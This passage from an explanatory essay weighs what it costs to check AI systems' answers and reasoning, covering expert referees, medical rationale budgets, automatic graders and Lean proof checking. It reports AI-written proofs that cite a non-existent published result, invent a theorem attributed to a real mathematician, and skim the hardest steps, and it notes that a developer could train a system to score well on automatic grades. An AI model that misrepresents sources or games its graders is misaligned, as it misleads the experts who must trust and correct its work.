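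The comparison is imperfect because most of these readers were not choosing between two systems. Some experiments also used unusually misleading questions or made half the answers wrong. Accepting a wrong answer can also be sensible. In a 2023 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes someone who correctly judges that a system is more likely to be right than they are, follows it, and turns out to be wrong. Most researchers would still count this as overreliance. The ratio is a fairer measure than the acceptance rate alone, because readers who trust a system more will accept more of both its right and its wrong answers.

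The ratio a reader needs also depends on how far apart the two systems are in accuracy. Suppose the better one is right 85 per cent of the time instead of 99, the other is still right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 yes-or-no cases, only the better system is right in 1,700 and only the other is right in 1,200, so a reader needs a ratio of 1,700/1,200, or about 1.4. With the radiologists' ratio of 3, a reader who sided with the less accurate system whenever its argument was convincing would be right in about 68 per cent of those cases. Readers like these could therefore improve decisions by weighing the arguments of two similarly accurate systems, but they should not overrule a far more accurate system because another system's argument sounds right.

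## What expert checking costs and how much machines can take over

A hospital that judges systems by the reasons they give has to pay people who know enough medicine to find the flaws in them. Measuring accuracy costs much less once the correct answers exist.

### Answer keys and expert graders

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports what it cost to put 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions to twelve language models. The cost ranged from $0.16 to $20.03 per model and totaled $60.60, or about a sixth of a cent per answer. This paid for generating the answers, and checking a chosen letter against the answer key costs practically nothing.

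Machines can also score short written answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from most of the questions and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the key. An expert reviewed 50 of its verdicts, on this and a related task, and agreed with 49. Luong and colleagues used a similar grader for short answers to olympiad problems, and it agreed with people on 791 of 800.

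An exam board pays for an answer key once, and anyone can then reuse it, but reasons are harder to score this way because each system words its argument differently and several arguments may be sound. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) needed five experts with olympiad-level experience to grade 435 proofs written by language models. The experts first practised together to agree on how to treat difficult cases. Forty-one per cent of the proofs had more than one grader, and the graders settled their disagreements by discussion.

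Medical projects have used many more people. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find errors in medical reasoning. It pairs correct chains of reasoning with versions that contain deliberate errors. One altered version cites a blood test result missing from the patient's record, yet still reaches the right diagnosis. The project employed 86 physicians to review 14,982 candidate cases, and a second physician checked the first one's work in 98.6 per cent of the records.

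Language models wrote some of the reasoning that was supposed to be correct, and the researchers kept it because it reached the right answer. Some steps could be wrong, so a hospital that bought a ready-made set of such arguments would still need experts to check it.

Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 cases that failed this test. Some of those corrections were presumably wrong, but the rule may also have removed the errors that models are worst at detecting.

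### The First Proof exercise

The First Proof project shows how much expert time the hardest checking takes. In February 2026, it published ten questions from its organisers' own research, whose answers had never appeared online, and gave the public a week to try them with AI. *First Proof* (2026) says a human expert has to assess each answer because a question may have several valid proofs or counterexamples. The organisers had no formal grading process, and according to Harvard, they found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also says that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review.

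The organisers therefore recruited referees for the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Four AI systems produced 39 proofs for ten new problems. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each proof to two or three specialists. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days in June, and the editors then combined the referees' reports into one verdict per proof.

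Referees had to decide whether a mistake called for minor or major revisions. The editors told them to ask whether they would need to see the correction or were confident that a specialist could fix the mistake. On one problem, the referees spent a long time on a claim that a system had presented as a published result but that was not in the literature. They thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

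Only specialists were likely to catch some of the errors. One system cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a weaker condition. On another problem, the same system invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A referee therefore cannot judge such a proof by checking only a few lines.

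If each referee worked eight hours a day, the meeting took 30 × 2 × 8 = 480 hours of their time, or about 12 hours per proof. At $150 an hour, that time would be worth $72,000, or about $1,850 per proof. The project gave its referees only modest research funding, so they donated most of this time. The estimate leaves out the time mathematicians spent writing the problems and checking the human solutions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten proofs for $117 in total, so the expert time spent checking each one was worth about 160 times what the proof cost to produce.

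The gap between the effort of checking answers and the price of generating them widened in the next round. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty reviewers again met for two days in October, while the cost of ten answers from OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had fallen to $36. The organisers also introduced negative scores for wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a scale from −1 to 1, with zero for a problem that a system declined to answer. One system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems. A rule like this discourages guesses and saves experts' time, since they have no proof to referee when a system declines a problem.

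### A budget for medical rationales

A medical rationale is much shorter than a research proof. Suppose that two graders each spend 20 minutes on every rationale, at $150 an hour, and make no mistakes. The hospital wants to know how often a system's correct answers come with flawed reasons, and it chooses those answers at random. To estimate a flaw rate p to within a margin d, with 95 per cent confidence, it needs about

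n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

rationales. If the rate is near 35 per cent, as Jin and colleagues found for GPT-4V, and the margin is five percentage points, n is about 350. The graders need 350 × 2 × 20 minutes, or about 233 hours, which costs $35,000. Halving the margin would quadruple the cost.

The hospital might instead want evidence that flaws are rare. If 1 per cent of a system's rationales had a flaw, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A sample of 300 without a single flaw therefore supports a rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases:

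| What the hospital wants to show | Rationales | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw rate near 35%, to within 5 points | 350 | 233 | $35,000 |
| A flaw rate near 35%, to within 2.5 points | 1,400 | 933 | $140,000 |
| A flaw rate below 1%, with no flaw found | 300 | 200 | $30,000 |
| A flaw rate below 0.1%, with no flaw found | 3,000 | 2,000 | $300,000 |

A good system is also likely to fail a test for rare flaws. A system with a true flaw rate of 0.5 per cent is well within the 1 per cent limit, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a flaw. If the graders find one flaw, the hospital needs about 475 cases in total to support the same claim.

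These costs depend heavily on the assumptions. Having a second grader read only 41 per cent of the rationales, the share that Ma's group graded more than once, would cut the first figure in the table from $35,000 to about $24,700. If each case took 12 hours, as the research proofs did, the same 350 cases would cost about $630,000.

The hospital has to pay for the study again each time the developer replaces the model. D'Amour and colleagues showed that two versions with the same test score can behave differently, so grades for the old version are weak evidence about the new one. With three new versions a year, the $35,000 study would cost $105,000 annually. Even then, the hospital could detect only large changes. With 350 rationales from each version, the measured flaw rates would have to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

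### Correcting for graders' mistakes

The budget assumes perfect graders, but experts disagree about the same rationale and can overlook the same flaw. A hospital can correct its results if it knows how often its graders go wrong. Let c be the share of flawed rationales that they catch, and a the share of sound rationales that they wrongly reject. If the true flaw rate is f, the graders will report a rate of

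r = f × c + (1 − f) × a

and rearranging this gives

f = (r − a) / (c − a)

Suppose the graders report flaws in 35 per cent of rationales, and that they flag 80 per cent of flawed rationales and 5 per cent of sound ones. The true share of flawed rationales is then (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 40 per cent. Dividing by 0.75 also widens the margin of error, so a margin of five percentage points becomes almost seven.

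To measure c and a, the hospital can mix in rationales whose flaws it already knows. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 such test cases by inserting errors into correct proofs, each matched to a deduction in the marking scheme. But the hospital must also pay graders to read these cases. If the graders caught 80 of 100 planted flaws, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent, which would put the flaw rate in the example between about 36 and 45 per cent. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to notice than those a system produces itself.

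Graders' mistakes matter most when flaws are rare. With the same graders and a true flaw rate of 0.5 per cent, a sample of 300 would produce about 16 rejections, only one or so for a real flaw. The hospital would have to pay someone to review all 16. If the graders never rejected a sound rationale but still missed a fifth of the flaws, supporting a rate below 1 per cent would take about 375 cases in which they found no flaws, instead of 300.

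### Automatic graders

A language model can grade a rationale for a small fraction of what an expert costs, so developers would like to use models instead. Luong's group built ProofAutoGrader from Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs, giving it the problem, a reference solution and marking guidelines along with each proof. Its average scores for different models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

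Correlations this high show that the grader can rank models, but it may still misjudge individual proofs. If a grader gave every proof two points too many or two too few, at random, most of these errors would cancel out over 30 proofs, and a model's average would typically be off by less than 0.4 points. A grader that added one point to every proof would not change the correlation. Luong's group still used human experts for its main results and describes automatic graders as not yet a perfect substitute for them.

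The experiments by Ma and colleagues show how large the errors on single proofs can be. They had six models grade proofs out of 7 and compared the results with the experts' grades. Each model graded once with only the problem and the proof, and again with a reference solution and a marking scheme:

| Grader | Average excess over experts, no help | Average excess, with help | Within one point of experts, no help | Within one point, with help |
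|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 49.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 46.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 0.63 | 36.6% | 62.7% |
| o4-mini | 1.57 | 0.76 | 49.5% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.58 | 0.73 | 33.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.82 | 31.9% | 39.7% |

Without help, every model gave higher marks than the experts. Most of the proofs were weak, so the models were mainly giving credit for bad arguments. With help, o3 had almost no average bias, but its marks still differed from the experts' by more than one point on nearly a quarter of the proofs. Two experts grading the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time.

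Ma's team could help its automatic grader because it had human solutions to all the competition problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from them. The experts considered about 85 per cent of the schemes reasonable. A hospital has no reference solution for a new patient, so its automatic grader would often work under conditions closer to those in the "no help" columns.

Giving a model more reference material does not always make it a more accurate grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks were within one point of the experts' on 70.0 per cent of the proofs when it had only the marking scheme, but on 62.7 per cent when it also had the reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as graders, and none agreed with the two experts who graded the same proofs as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

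Ospanov's group lowered the average grading error by 14 per cent compared with the grader from Ma's group. They had a model write arguments for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair the arguments were, focusing more on the grades that seemed most likely.

In medicine, Zheng's group tested 20 models that it had not trained for the task. The best, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4 per cent on a measure that balances finding wrong steps against accepting right ones. A much smaller model, trained on about 6,900 questions from the same project, scored 86.6 per cent. Physicians' corrections to the training data raised the share of wrong steps this model caught by 6.55 percentage points and reduced its false alarms on correct reasoning from 5.6 to 2.1 per cent. Researchers can therefore reuse experts' work to some extent by training a grader on it.

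The trained model still missed nearly half of the cases that lacked a necessary earlier step and about a third of those that lacked a safety check. These omissions are among the most dangerous flaws in a medical argument. The score of 86.6 per cent may also overstate the model's performance, because the researchers created the errors in the training and test cases by the same method, and a new system might make different mistakes.

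Automatic graders are more dependable when a person only needs help choosing among attempts. Ma's group had a model write 16 proofs for each problem and used different graders to pick the best one. The proofs their grader picked averaged 4.14 points out of 7. Those picked by a simple grader that only judged proofs right or wrong averaged 2.48, and choosing by the experts' grades would have given an average of 4.62.

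A hospital can also use an automatic grader to reduce the number of rationales its experts read, even if the grader is often wrong. Suppose it grades 5,000 rationales, rejects 2,000 and passes 3,000. Experts then read 100 chosen at random from each group. They find flaws in 70 of the rejected rationales and 10 of those that passed, so the estimated flaw rate for the whole set is

0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.34

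with a margin of about five percentage points. Without the automatic grader, the experts would have to read about 340 rationales to get the same margin. Under the earlier assumptions, reading 200 takes 133 hours and costs $20,000.

This estimate is valid however poor the automatic grader is, because the experts sample both groups. If the grader had sorted the rationales at random, the estimate would only have been less precise, with a margin of nearly seven points. The hospital would be misled if it relied on the automatic grades alone, or let a developer train the system to score well on them.

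### Proof checkers

In formal mathematics, machines can take over almost all of the checking. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each step of a proof is valid. It applies fixed rules and does not estimate how convincing a step is, so fluent writing cannot affect the result.

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's model Claude and consisting of 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It holds that wherever this function equals zero, apart from the "trivial" cases −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is ½.

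The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is too long to referee in the usual way. Reading it once at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours, more than 20 years of full-time work, and cost about $7 million at $150 an hour. The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that Lean had processed all 175,187 files without an error by that afternoon. Lean's kernel then accepted every file, and a separately written checker, nanoda, accepted the complete proof in less than 28 minutes.

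The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics on which the proof relies. The certificate confirms four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- The files compile. Dozens of people had done this on their own machines and obtained the same proof.
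- The proof establishes the right statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted it.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, someone could add the desired result as a new axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

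The first item on the list still required human judgement, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a hospital's program never sends home a patient over 65 with low blood pressure, but by mistake writes "over 65 and under 65". No patient fits that description, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it no matter how the program treats real patients.

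*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The statement is also short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the rest support it. An expert who wants to know what Alpöge proved can read those two files and the definitions they use.

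Less famous problems may not have a carefully checked statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This leaves specialists roughly 156 statements to compare, which should still be far less work than refereeing 156 proofs. A mathematician also has to judge whether a result matters, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report on an earlier set of ten OpenAI results.

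Lean can also help locate a fault. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a mathematician's 2026 essay, describes how a reviewer advised its author to formalise an argument before submitting it anywhere. The author spent months on this with AI coding agents, and the attempt showed exactly where the proof failed.

Most decisions lack the exact definitions and axioms that Lean needs, but part of a medical decision can sometimes be stated this exactly. Suppose System A is an ordinary program that adds up a patient's CURB-65 points and advises admission at 3 or more. A programmer could state this rule in Lean and prove that the program follows it for every possible input. The hospital would then not need experts to check thousands of outputs for arithmetic mistakes.

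The proof would take the inputs and the rule as given. It could not show that the 78-year-old woman was really confused when the nurse recorded that she was, or that 3 is the right threshold. A doctor has to examine her to settle the first point, and researchers need data on many patients to settle the second. She may also prefer to be treated at home despite the risk, and there are no axioms from which Lean could derive how much weight that preference should have.
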